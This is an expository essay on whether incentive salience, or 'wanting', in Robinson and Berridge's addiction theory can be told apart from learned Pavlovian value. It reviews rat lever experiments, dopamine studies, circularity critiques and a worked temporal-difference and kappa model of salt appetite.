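# Whether incentive salience can be told apart from learned Pavlovian value

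## Cues, rewards and the two ideas to be told apart

Incentive salience is the pull that a reward, or a signal of reward, exerts on an animal at the moment the animal meets it. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge gave the idea its best-known form in their 1993 theory of drug addiction. They call it "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from everyday wanting. Some critics think the idea is circular, because the evidence for "wanting" is the same behaviour that "wanting" should explain. Others think it is a new name for a concept learning theorists already had, the value that an animal has learned to attach to the signal.

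### A rat and a lever

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes an experiment in which a metal lever occasionally slides into a rat's test chamber, together with a sound, and the rat gets a squirt of sugar solution through a tube that leads into its mouth. The squirt comes whatever the rat does, but after some repetitions the rat walks up to the lever when it appears and nibbles it. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have kept nibbling even if they had lost some of the sugar by doing so.

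The lever is the cue, or "conditioned stimulus", a signal that the experimenters have paired with an outcome. The sugar is that outcome, or "unconditioned stimulus". In Pavlovian learning, the cue itself comes to trigger the response, whether or not the response affects the outcome. In instrumental learning, the animal learns that its own act brings the outcome, as when pressing a bar delivers a food pellet. We can explain bar-pressing by the pellet it produces. We can't explain the nibbling that way, because nibbling the lever doesn't produce the sugar. Something about the lever must therefore have changed for the rat, and the dispute is about what changed.

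The rat has not simply mistaken the lever for food. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1975 experiment by Timberlake and Grant in which the cue for food was another rat. The hungry rats eagerly approached and groomed the other rat but did not try to eat it.

Rats differ in how they respond to a food cue. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, describe rats that learn that a lever comes before food in a tray. Some go to the lever and sniff, nibble and even bite it, which is called sign-tracking. Others respond to the lever by going to the tray and nibbling that, which is called goal-tracking. In *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, which used data from 1,878 rats, only about 35% reliably approached the food cue.

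Whether rats approach a cue also depends on the kind of cue. In *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus* (Meyer, Cogan and Robinson, 2014), all the rats became goal-trackers when the cue was a tone instead of a lever. Yet the tone was an equally effective conditioned reinforcer (a cue that animals will work to obtain for its own sake) for rats that sign-tracked a lever and rats that did not. Approach is therefore a convenient but incomplete sign of a cue's pull.

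Another sign is that a cue can make an animal work harder, an effect called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. Suppose a rat learns in one set of sessions that a sound comes before sugar, and in separate sessions that pressing a bar produces sugar. When experimenters then play the sound while the rat is free to press, it presses harder. The sound was never paired with pressing, so a learned habit of pressing at the sound can't explain the effect. In specific transfer, the rat works harder for the same outcome that the cue predicts, while in general transfer it works harder for a different one, usually something related such as another food.

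Berridge and colleagues treat approach, transfer and conditioned reinforcement as the three signs of "wanting". They give less weight to conditioned reinforcement because habit could sometimes produce it without incentive salience.

Experimenters usually run the transfer test, and many others, as an extinction test, in which they present the cue but withhold the outcome. If the rat received sugar during the test, it could learn from it, and any change in its behaviour might reflect that new learning. Without the sugar, the rat must rely on its past learning and its present bodily condition. It can still learn that the sugar has stopped coming, so the first few presentations of the cue are the most informative.

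### From drives to "wanting"

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists explained motivation by drives. According to these theories, hunger was an unpleasant state that pushed an animal to eat, and relief from it was the reward. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, credits the end of this view mainly to experiments in the 1960s that used electrodes in the brain, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus. Rats worked eagerly to switch the current on, and the same current made them start eating, drinking or mating when the experimenters gave it freely. Drive theory can't explain why rats would work for a current that made them hungry, since hunger should be a punishment.

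Berridge also reviews evidence that the attraction of food and its cues seems to motivate rats more than escape from discomfort does. Rats typically do not eat more in a place where they have repeatedly been hungry, but a cue for food that they ate while hungry can make them eat later, when they are no longer hungry.

In Berridge's account, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a pleasant outcome takes on some of the outcome's motivational properties, so the cue can trigger seeking and consuming and, to a degree, pleasure. Bindra had already written in 1969 that a central motive state "arises from an interaction of physiological state and incentive stimuli" (quoted in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*).

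Physiologists already knew by the 1980s that the pleasantness of a reward depends on bodily need, an effect called alliesthesia. Food tastes better to the hungry, and sea water, normally nasty, tastes good to an animal short of sodium. In that decade, Frederick Toates suggested that bodily state acts on learned cues in the same way. If he was right, the sugar lever should attract a hungry rat more strongly than a full one, even when both have learned exactly the same thing about it, and most of the later argument starts from that possibility.

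In *The neural basis of drug craving*, Robinson and Berridge (1993) adopted this framework with one change. They distinguished "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, which they note neither Bindra nor Toates had done. Addiction seemed to require the distinction, because addicts often increasingly crave a drug even as they enjoy it less.

Robinson and Berridge split incentive motivation into three processes. Pleasure normally comes first, when the animal meets the reward. Associative learning then ties the pleasure to a cue or an act. The third process, the attribution of incentive salience, makes the cue attractive and hard to ignore. Robinson and Berridge insist that this third process is not a prediction of pleasure, and that an animal could expect pleasure from something without "wanting" it. Their example is a starving person who can see food but can't reach it. The sight torments the person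 more than it pleases them, but they still intensely "want" the food.

They assigned the process to the brain's dopamine system. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and the most relevant part of the system, the mesolimbic pathway, runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and other forebrain structures. On their theory, repeated drug use leaves this system over-responsive for a very long time, perhaps permanently, and "wanting" grows while "liking" does not. They acknowledged that a change in any one of the three processes would look, by most measures of an animal's behaviour, just like a change in another.

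In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) used a toxin that kills dopamine neurons to test which reward processes survive the loss of dopamine. Their rats lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, a neighbouring region. Animals in this condition will starve even with food in front of them, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. Berridge and Robinson put tastes directly into the rats' mouths and scored their facial reactions. The rats reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine. They could learn to dislike a taste through taste aversion conditioning, and the sedative diazepam raised their "liking" in the usual way. Berridge and Robinson concluded that animals need dopamine for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them or for learning new likes and dislikes.

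This is strong evidence about pleasure but weaker evidence about learning, because learning to dislike a taste is very different from learning that a lever comes before sugar. Berridge and Robinson seem to have recognized this difference, since their discussion has a question mark in the heading "Not reward learning?" but none in "Not anhedonia" (anhedonia is the loss of pleasure).

The theory distinguishes three things that ordinary speech does not separate. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward, which researchers infer from facial expressions. Sweet tastes make human babies, apes and rats lick their lips, and bitter ones make them gape. Conscious desire, or wanting without quotation marks, rests on explicit memories and on beliefs about what an act will bring. "Wanting" needs neither pleasure nor such beliefs, and a person may be unaware of it. Berridge and colleagues give the example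 of crack users who search for white granules that they know are not cocaine. The separation from pleasure does not prove that "wanting" differs from learned value, because a learned value is not a pleasure either. A rat could learn that the lever is worth a great deal, and act on that, without enjoying anything at the time.

### The value a rat has learned

The rival explanation of the nibbling is that the lever has acquired Pavlovian value, which is the worth an animal assigns to a cue because of the outcome it predicts, whatever the animal does. Dayan and Berridge distinguish two ways a brain could arrive at such a value.

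A cached value is a stored running estimate of future reward. Each time the lever appears and sugar follows, the rat's brain registers the difference between the reward it got and the reward it expected. This prediction error moves the estimate up or down. After many pairings the lever has a high cached value, which doesn't include any record that sugar was the reason. Using the value takes no calculation, but only further experience can change it. If a cached value controls the rat's nibbling at the lever, a rat that has drunk its fill of sugar water should at first nibble as eagerly as ever when shown the lever in an extinction test.

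The tests are harder to design because, as Dayan and Berridge remark, bodily condition is generally part of what an animal learns about. A rat could therefore keep one tag for "lever while hungry" and another for "lever while full". A difference between hungry and full rats would then show only that they had met the lever in both conditions before. But a rat can fill in a tag only by experience, so a bodily condition it has never been in has no tag of its own.

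A model-based value is one the brain calculates when it needs it. The rat knows that the lever leads to sugar, and it knows separately what sugar is worth to it now. If the rat drinks all the sugar water it wants, its interest in the lever should fall at once, before it has ever experienced the lever being followed by sugar it did not want. Calculating value this way requires much more computation when there is a long chain of future events, but here there is only one step, from the lever to the sugar water.

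Another weakness is that it relies on the outcome's present worth, which the animal usually gets from a memory of tasting the outcome in the same bodily condition. Psychologists call forming such a memory incentive learning. An animal in an entirely new condition has no such memory, which is why experiments on rats that need salt for the first time have become so important to the debate.

When Zhang, Berridge and colleagues published *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* in 2009, computational researchers had long assumed, with few exceptions, that Pavlovian values are cached. In the paper's model, the learned association is only an input, which the current state of the body and brain adjusts when the animal meets the cue. If cached value were the only rival to incentive salience, the two would be fairly easy to tell apart. An experimenter could keep the learning fixed, change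 the animal's bodily state, and see whether the cue's pull changes immediately.

Model-based value also changes with bodily condition, so this test cannot separate it from incentive salience. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) measured the dopamine that a food cue releases in the nucleus accumbens of rats, before and after the rats had eaten their fill. The release fell rapidly, with no new pairing of the cue and the unwanted food. A single cached value cannot easily produce that result, but model-based value and incentive salience both can. Dayan and Berridge even describe the incentive salience of a salt cue as model-based. Berridge, one of the founders of incentive salience theory, has thus conceded a good deal of common ground, and it is fair to ask how much the two ideas still differ.

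Berridge (2023) argues that incentive salience can separate completely from learned predictions, even to the point of creating desire for an outcome that the animal remembers and predicts to be bad. He is replying to people who define desire as nothing more than the prediction of gain. To distinguish incentive salience from cached value, he needs a case in which a cue's pull changes while the animal's experience stays the same. To distinguish it from model-based value, he needs stronger evidence that the pull can change while the predicted present worth of the outcome does not, or stay the same while that worth changes. Is there any situation in which a cue's pull and its learned value must differ, and has anyone observed it?

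## Is "wanting" defined by the behaviour it explains?

To find a case in which a cue's pull differs from its learned value, we need a way to measure the pull. The obvious way is to watch the animal, but this leads to the charge of circularity. We say that a rat walks up to a lever and nibbles it because it "wants" the lever, and our evidence that it "wants" the lever is that it walks up and nibbles it.

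Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Researchers infer that a cue has incentive salience from what the animal does. It approaches the cue, or works harder when the cue appears.
2. They then cite incentive salience as the reason why the animal approaches and works.
3. A cause that we know only through its effect tells us nothing new about that effect.

So "wanting" explains nothing.

The first two steps fairly describe a good deal of research. The third depends on the word "only", which the first step does not justify. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. This is not circular, because a blood test could confirm the infection separately. The charge of circularity therefore succeeds against "wanting" only if we have no evidence of it besides approach and effort.

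Psychologists have long discussed this objection to motives of all kinds. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, cite examples from 1939 and 1959, the later one by Bindra, whose ideas about cues became part of incentive salience theory. They are severe critics of motives as explanations, but they reject this objection. They give the example of the need for competence, a supposed human motive to master one's surroundings. A psychologist who infers this need from watching people persist at puzzles can predict that they will also explore, even if the original observation didn't include exploring. They cite Berridge's review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) for this point about prediction.

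*Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* makes a narrower criticism that names "wanting" directly. Experiments on people often measure "wanting" by how much work someone will do for a reward. The guidelines accept such measures for separating "wanting" from "liking", but object to them in studies of what causes behaviour, because they "confound hedonic motivation with behavior". If we score people's "wanting" for crisps by how hard they will work for crisps, we can't then use "wanting" to explain how hard they work. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing another measure.

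Critics who make the renaming charge accept that something real draws the rat to the lever, but they think learning theory already had a name for it. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls treats "wanting" as a label for "classically conditioned approach behaviour to rewards". He accepts that dopamine controls the learning involved, that this learning contributes to addiction, and that it can influence what an animal does to get food. In his own theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and the same specification explains both why an animal works for a reward and its emotion when the reward arrives. His version of the renaming charge is mild, because calling the behaviour conditioned approach leaves open what the animal has learned. A stronger critic would say that the animal has learned a value and that "wanting"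 is nothing more than this value.

A critic can't fully argue both that "wanting" is an empty concept and that it is learned value under another name. If it is learned value, it explains everything that learned value explains, so it isn't empty.

### The case of thirst

A rat's thirst, like its "wanting", can't be observed directly. Psychologists usually credit the standard defence of such hidden variables to Neal Miller, who used thirst as his example in 1959.

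Suppose we can make a rat thirsty in three ways: by withholding water, feeding it dry food, or injecting it with a salt solution. We also have three measures: how much water it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, and how much bitter quinine we must add to the water before it stops drinking. Without a hidden variable, we need nine laws, one for each pairing of a cause with a measure. If all the causes act on thirst, and thirst acts on all the measures, we need only six.

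Linking *n* causes to *m* measures takes *n* × *m* laws without a hidden variable such as thirst, and *n* + *m* with one. With one cause and one measure, adding thirst requires two laws where one would do. The circularity charge concerns an even worse case, with one measure and no known cause.

The saving matters less than the prediction that comes with it. If the causes affect behaviour only through thirst, then any two treatments that make the rat drink the same amount must also make it press equally fast and tolerate the same amount of quinine. Suppose a salt injection matched a day without water on drinking but made the rat press twice as fast. A single variable could not then explain both results. A defender might reply that something else had interfered with one of the measures, as a sore paw would slow a rat's pressing however thirsty it was. That reply needs evidence of the interference,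 because without it the defender could explain away any disagreement between the measures.

According to *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, drive theorists defined a drive partly by how an experimenter produces it, for example by withholding food for a stated number of hours, and partly by behaviour that varies with the length of deprivation, such as running, bar-pressing and eating.

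They were less clear about whether a drive was a real thing inside the animal or a shorthand for these relations. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) observed that Clark Hull, the leading drive theorist, treated "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities" as roughly the same notion. The difference matters here because Robinson and Berridge present incentive salience as a real process that depends on dopamine, not just a convenient shorthand.

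One way to show that a motive is real is to change it and see whether behaviour changes. In *Motivational constructs*, a reply to Murayama and Jach, Scarantino (2025) relies on the view that A causes B if intervening on A is an effective way of changing B. We can change how much an animal drinks by changing its thirst, so thirst is a cause of drinking. This remains true even if physiologists can describe in detail the processes that make up thirst.

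Murayama and Jach complain that psychologists use motives to explain behaviour without explaining what the motives are or how they produce it. They call this the black-box problem. Their complaint is about broad human motives such as the need for competence, and it applies less to "wanting". Defenders of "wanting" say that it depends on the cue's history of pairing with a reward, on bodily state, and on the condition of the mesolimbic dopamine system, which drugs can alter. An experimenter can set all of these before the animal does anything.

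### Do the measures agree?

With those three inputs, we can apply the thirst test to "wanting" by comparing four measures: approach to the cue, Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, work to obtain the cue, and the firing of neurons or release of dopamine when the cue appears. If a single hidden variable linked the inputs to the measures, we would need seven laws instead of twelve.

A history of pairing affects all four, at least in some animals and with some cues. Every theory of learning predicts this, so the agreement is weak evidence. There is also an exception, since the rats in Meyer and colleagues' experiments would work to hear a tone that they did not approach. One could reply that a tone, unlike a lever, gives a rat nothing to walk up to and nibble. That seems reasonable, and experimenters can check it with other kinds of cue. But if it is right, a rat's failure to approach a cue does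 not show that "wanting" is absent.

The evidence on bodily state is more mixed. When Robke and colleagues let rats eat their fill, the dopamine released by a food cue fell quickly. But Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues (2022), in *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value*, cite experiments in which cues for M&Ms, or pictures of cigarettes shown to smokers, increased people's consumption even after they had consumed the same thing to satiety. At face value, these results suggest that satiety reduced the dopamine response to cues but not the cues' effect on consumption. The comparison is rough, however, because the species and rewards differed. The cues could also have increased consumption by less after satiety than before it.

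Drugs provide better evidence of a cause that experimenters can control. *The dark side of emotion*, a review of addiction research, describes rats on stimulants that compulsively pressed a lever for a cue that had come before water. Conversely, Berridge and Robinson's rats stopped eating after losing nearly all the dopamine in two brain regions. However, the rats on stimulants were working to obtain the cue, and Berridge and colleagues trust that behavioural sign least.

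*The dark side of emotion* also writes "conditioned reinforcement/incentive salience" as if the two terms meant the same thing. If they did, the circularity charge would succeed, because a drug that made rats work harder for a cue would increase incentive salience by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Measuring neural firing instead of behaviour doesn't settle the question, because the firing also has to be interpreted. The same review treats recordings from dopamine neurons in primates as evidence about the brain basis of incentive salience, but many learning theorists interpret the response of such neurons to a reward cue as a prediction error. Bosulu and colleagues associate the midbrain area where the dopamine neurons lie more with predicting reward, and the nucleus accumbens more with giving value to that prediction. Whichever interpretation is correct, the firing can't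 serve as a neutral measure of "wanting" while researchers dispute whether "wanting" is anything more than prediction.

A shared variable behind these measures is plausible, but the evidence does not show that it is the only one. Most of the results come from separate experiments, each with one input and one or two measures, but the thirst test requires comparing inputs across several measures. For example, an experimenter would need to find a drug dose and a period of hunger that increase a rat's approach to a lever equally, then check whether they also have equal effects on transfer and on how hard the rat works to obtain the lever.

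### Measuring "wanting" in people

With people, it seems simpler to ask. Some researchers have participants rate "How much do you want to eat this item right now?", an example given in *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*. This avoids measuring the motive by the behaviour it should explain. But the question is about conscious desire, and incentive salience need not be conscious. A person may well answer by imagining how good the food would taste. The rating would then measure the food's predicted worth, which "wanting" is supposed to differ from.

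As a further reason to distrust self-report, Berridge cites an experiment in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them and then received a pitcher of fruit drink. After happy faces, thirsty participants poured more, drank more of what they had poured, and were willing to pay more for the drink than after neutral faces. After angry faces, all of these measures fell. Mood ratings did not change in either case, and the faces affected only people who were already thirsty.

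This comes closer to the thirst test than most human research, since several measures rose and fell together and bodily state made a difference. It is weaker evidence for unconscious "wanting", because the participants rated their mood, not their desire for the drink, and may have known that they wanted it. The faces were also not learned cues for the drink. The price someone will pay is a fairly deliberate judgement of what a thing is worth, so the faces could have changed the predicted worth of the drink.

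In Berridge's other example, addicts will under some conditions work for infusions of cocaine and choose them over salt water, even when the dose is so low that they report feeling nothing. This separates "wanting" from pleasure, but not from learned value.

Brain scans have a different problem. Bosulu and colleagues combined 22 articles to find the brain regions involved in "wanting". They modelled it as the response to a cue that predicts a reward and triggers reward seeking, and selected articles that compared such a cue with one that predicted no reward. They found consistent activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain, the striatum and the pallidum. These results show where the brain responds to predicted reward, but not whether "wanting" is a further process, because any such process would change along with predicted reward in this comparison.

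The rewards in those studies were mostly money or points, and the selection criteria did not require any difference in deprivation. Bosulu and colleagues put hunger in a separate group of 16 articles on "needing" so that they could compare it with "wanting". That suited their purposes but left out variation in bodily state, the input that would best distinguish "wanting" from a cached value.

Ratings, prices, effort and scans may therefore measure different things that share a name. Psychologists call treating such things as the same a jingle fallacy. Critics who say "wanting" is only a new name for learned value are alleging the opposite error, a jangle fallacy, in which one thing is treated as two because it has two names.

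Scarantino raises a similar worry about the need for competence, which has to cover both a student exploring possible degree subjects and a rat exploring a maze. He points out that chemists can make useful generalizations about water but not about air, which is too much of a mixture. "Wanting" might turn out to be a mixture too, if the term has to cover both a rat nibbling a lever and a person's brain response to a cue for money. This is less of a problem for the animal research, because it at least uses similar cues, rewards and actions from one experiment to the next.

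### Why the renaming charge survives

The circularity charge fails against the best animal experiments because experimenters can manipulate the causes of "wanting" independently of the behaviour it explains. They can pair a cue with sugar, make a rat hungry or give it a drug, and then predict what it will do. If a drug that should increase "wanting" left approach, transfer and work for the cue unchanged, that would be evidence against the theory, which would be impossible if "wanting" were just a word for the behaviour. The charge still applies to any study that measures "wanting" by effort and then uses it to explain the same effort.

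None of this answers the renaming charge, because a critic can accept the same causes and measures but call what links them "Pavlovian value" instead of "wanting". Pairing a cue with sugar increases its cached value. Hunger increases the model-based value of a cue for food. Dopamine drugs could also change a learned value, if dopamine carries the prediction errors that build it up. The critic's account still needs only seven laws instead of twelve.

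The philosopher Elliott Sober has described a similar problem in research on chimpanzees. *Snipping or Editing?* explains that some researchers think chimpanzees predict what a rival will do by reasoning about its mental states, while others think they reason only about how it tends to behave. Sober draws the competing hypotheses as flow charts from stimulus to behaviour, with different variables in between. Showing that some variable must link stimulus to behaviour does not settle which variable it is.

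Scarantino's test doesn't settle the question either. If a drug changes how hard a rat works for a cue, whatever the drug acted on is a cause of the work. To show that this cause is "wanting" and not learned value, we would need a drug that changes one without changing the other. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes such cases, where a cue's motivational value comes to differ from the value the animal learned. They are evidence that "wanting" differs from a cached value, but not that it differs from a model-based one.

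## Stored value, and the formula that lets bodily state change it

A change in bodily state can separate a cue's pull from its cached value only if the cached value stays the same when the body changes. The standard account of how a brain could store such a value, temporal-difference learning, implies that it should stay the same. Temporal-difference learning is a method from computer science that many neuroscientists use as a model of dopamine.

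### How a brain could store a value

Divide time into steps, and let *r* be the reward that a rat gets in a given step, with a minus sign if the event is nasty. The value of the rat's present situation is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

*V* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its worth, and one two steps away for 81%. When rewards depend on chance, the value is the average of the sum of discounted rewards.

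The rat can't calculate the sum directly, because it would have to wait for its whole future to happen. But everything after the first term is just the value of the next situation, discounted by one step. A correct set of values must therefore satisfy

*V*(now) = *r* + γ*V*(next)

If the rat's stored values don't satisfy this equation, the gap between the two sides is the prediction error, δ:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

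The rat has all three quantities to hand. One is the reward it has just received and the other two are stored numbers, so it needs no knowledge of what leads to what. It then corrects the stored value by some fraction of the error, called the learning rate, α:

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + αδ

Suppose a lever slides into a rat's cage and the rat gets a squirt of disgustingly strong salt solution. To keep the arithmetic easy, we set the reward at −2, the lever's starting value at 0 and the learning rate at 0.5. We count the lever and the squirt as a single step and assume that no further reward follows, so *V*(next) is zero.

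| Trial | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −1.75 | −0.25 | −1.88 |
| 5 | −1.88 | −0.13 | −1.94 |

The error halves on each trial, and after ten trials the value is −2 to two decimal places.

Suppose a light always comes on one step before the lever. No salt arrives in the light's step, so the light can only get its value from the lever's. On the first trial the light's value doesn't change, because the lever's stored value is still zero. Once the lever's value has reached −2, the light's value moves towards 0.9 × −2, or −1.8. Dayan and Berridge call this use of one estimate to build another "bootstrapping". It makes early learning inefficient, because the first estimates are wrong.

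Next, we deplete the rat's sodium for the first time in its life. The solution that disgusted it would now taste good, with a reward of, say, +3. When the lever slides in, the rat hasn't tasted any salt since its body changed. Its stored value for the lever is still −2, because the update rule has no term for sodium and there has been no new prediction error. A rat that relied on this value would back away from the lever as it did before.

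If the rat tastes the solution, the prediction error is 3 − (−2), or 5, and the lever's value rises to +0.5. A second taste raises it to +1.75. The rat would soon learn to approach the lever, but only after tasting the salt.

In an extinction test, the lever appears but no salt follows. The error is then 0 − (−2), or +2, so the value rises to −1, then to −0.5, and on towards zero. The rat can learn that the lever has become harmless, but this learning can never make the lever's value positive. If a sodium-deficient rat approaches the lever in such a test, especially the first time it appears, the cached value can't explain the approach. Storing a separate value for each bodily condition wouldn't explain it either, because this condition is new to the rat.

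### Is incentive salience just this number?

In *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003), McClure, Daw and Montague proposed that incentive salience is the expected future reward, *V*. On their account, dopamine carries the prediction error. It both teaches the brain the values and biases the animal towards acts that lead to more reward than expected. They matched these roles to Berridge and Robinson's claim that dopamine attributes incentive salience to things and then puts it to use.

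This is the renaming charge in mathematical form, though McClure and colleagues meant it to reconcile the two camps. They thought the camps largely agreed but used different languages, and that the equations would make incentive salience easier to test.

The prediction error behaves much as an incentive salience signal should. Suppose a rat has learned that sugar follows a lever, so the lever has a value of +2, and the lever appears when the rat expects nothing. No reward has arrived yet, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0, or 1.8. When the sugar comes, the error is 2 − 2, or zero, because the rat already expected it. The signal therefore occurs at the cue, before the reward, and is larger for more valuable cues.

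This also explains why descriptions of the proposal differ. McClure and colleagues identify incentive salience with the value, while Dayan and Berridge say they suggested that the prediction error has the right properties to act as the incentive salience signal. For a cue that appears unexpectedly, the value and the prediction error differ only by the discount factor.

McClure and colleagues tested their idea against an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp. Ikemoto and Panksepp trained rats to run along a one-armed maze for sugar solution, then reduced dopamine function, either by injecting the inhibitory transmitter GABA into the midbrain area where many dopamine neurons lie or by blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens. The rats ran much more slowly but drank a normal amount when the experimenters moved them to the bottle.

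McClure and colleagues simulated the maze as five positions, with a reward of 1 in the goal box and 0 everywhere else. The simulated rat considers one move at a time and accepts it with a probability of

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(δ − *b*)))

Here δ is the prediction error that the move would produce, *m* sets how strongly the error affects the choice, and *b* stands for the dopamine block. If *m* is 1 and a move would produce no error, the rat accepts it half the time without the block and about 27% of the time when *b* is 1. With the block, it hesitates more at every position and takes longer to reach the goal, even though its stored values haven't yet changed.

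Wise and colleagues' best evidence comes from rats given low doses of pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The rats ran normally at first, but on the second day of testing, a week later, they slowed from trial to trial, much like undrugged rats that had stopped finding food in the goal box.

The equations explain this delay. When a trained rat finds the food it expected, the prediction error is zero. The drug subtracts *b* from that, so the brain receives a negative error, as if the food had been disappointing. With *b* at 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.5, the goal's value would fall from 1 to 0.9 after one visit, although the food had not changed. The loss then spreads back to earlier positions in the maze.

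Berridge and Robinson had described something similar in words, which they called "reboosting": each new experience of the reward renews the cue's incentive salience. But McClure and colleagues point out that the verbal version left it unclear whether the rats would slow down gradually, whereas the equations predict that they will. This is a real success for the identity claim, because it links a drug's immediate effect on action to its slower effect on learning.

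The first experiment fits less well. Running and licking both lead to sugar, so the basic model can't explain why the block slowed running but not licking. McClure and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also assuming that licking is automatic. They think Berridge and Robinson's original theory has the same difficulty, since it treats consumption as a sign of incentive salience. The rats also moved about less in the start box, so part of their slowness may have been unrelated to the goal's value.

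A larger gap in the identity claim is that none of these experiments changed what the reward was worth to the animal. In the simulation, the goal is worth 1 whether the rat is starving or full. Dayan and Berridge note that McClure and colleagues made their proposal without considering revaluation experiments. Dayan and Balleine had already argued in 2002 that hunger affects Pavlovian responses too directly for a single set of stored values to explain them.

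Two suggestions could be added to the model without giving up the stored number, but neither would make our sodium-deficient rat approach the salt lever. Some theorists have suggested that dopamine makes all responses more vigorous, but this would make the rat run away from the lever faster. Others have suggested that an animal responds less in a new bodily state because the situation seems less familiar, which would make the rat run away more slowly.

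### Adding kappa to the formula

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* represents the present condition of the body and brain by a factor, kappa (κ), which changes the immediate reward term in the formula and leaves the rest alone. The model comes in two forms, one that multiplies and one that adds:

Pull = κ*r* + γ*V*(next)

Pull = *r* + log κ + γ*V*(next)

Kappa is always positive. It equals 1 when the animal's condition is the same as during learning, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, both forms then give the ordinary learned value. A kappa above 1 represents an appetite or increased sensitivity to the reward, and one below 1 represents something like satiety.

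For our salt lever, the immediate reward is −2 and nothing comes after it. Using natural logarithms, the two forms give these results:

| Kappa | Multiplying: κ × (−2) | Adding: −2 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | −10 | −0.4 |
| 7.4 | −14.8 | 0 |
| 148 | −296 | +3 |

The multiplying form can make the rat's aversion weaker or stronger but can never turn it into attraction, because a positive number times −2 is always negative. The adding form can produce attraction because it adds the natural logarithm of 148, which is about 5, to −2, giving about +3.

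For a nasty cue, increasing kappa also lowers the cue's pull under multiplication but raises it under addition. So neither form is just a slight variation on the other, at least for salt.

The paper's simulations use a learned value of −1.3 and kappas from 0.1 to 5. In the adding form, a kappa of 5 raises the cue's value to about +0.3, and a kappa of 4 raises it to just under +0.1. A kappa of 2 leaves it at −0.6, so a moderate appetite would make the cue less repellent but not attractive.

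Zhang and colleagues rejected multiplying by a negative number because it would reverse the order of a group of related rewards. Suppose that three salt solutions, from weak to strong, have values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying them by −1.5 gives 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so the most disgusting solution becomes the best. Adding 5 instead gives 4, 3 and 2, so the weakest solution remains the best. Zhang and colleagues think that real reversals usually preserve the order, so that when a whole group of rewards becomes unpleasant, the former favourite is often still "the best of a bad lot".

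Kappa acts only when the animal meets the cue, so the stored −2 remains in memory. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a firewall between motivation and learning. They use "decision utility" for a cue's worth in driving behaviour and "predicted utility" for how good the animal expects the outcome to be. In their model, decision utility can differ greatly from predicted utility.

Restoring the rat's sodium would test whether the stored value stayed intact while the lever was attractive. If it did, the lever should repel the rat again as soon as kappa returns to 1, without any relearning. If the stored value was overwritten, the attraction should persist until the rat has a new experience of the salt.

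### Which cue gets the kappa?

A rat short of sodium needs salt, so its response to a sugar cue should not change. If we applied a kappa of 148 to a sugar lever with a learned value of +2, the multiplying form would give +296 and the adding form +7. In the salt experiments, the response to the sugar cue stayed about the same, so the sugar cue's kappa must stay at 1 while the salt cue's rises.

A cue that has never predicted anything has a learned value of 0. Multiplying that value by 148 correctly leaves it at 0, but adding 5 would make the cue highly attractive. The adding form, which we need for the salt cue, gives the right answer for a neutral cue only if that cue's kappa stays at 1.

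Kappa is therefore a set of numbers, one for each combination of a bodily need and the reward that meets it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* builds this into the model and uses it to explain why people addicted to drugs mostly "want" drugs and people who binge on food mostly "want" food. But something must match each cue to the right kappa, and Dayan and Berridge argue that this requires a brain that knows the outcomes.

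The model allows some spillover between needs. Zhang and colleagues mention that some people addicted to cocaine also become hypersexual, and that some compulsive gamblers have other addictions. Allowing for spillover is descriptively sensible, but it makes the model harder to refute. The model fits the results whether the sugar cue stays the same (kappa is specific to salt) or also becomes more attractive (kappa has spilled over). For the model to rule anything out, researchers would have to specify in advance which needs can affect which cues, and by how much.

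The formula makes a sharper prediction about two cues in a row, such as a light that comes on one step before the salt lever. No salt arrives during the light's step, so kappa has no effect there, and the light's pull is 0.9 times the lever's stored value, which is still −2. That gives −1.8 for the light, compared with +3 for the lever. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a sodium-deficient rat will avoid the light and then approach the lever.

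A rat using a full model-based calculation would instead work out that the light leads to the lever, the lever leads to salt, and salt is now worth +3. The light would then be worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, and both cues should attract the rat.

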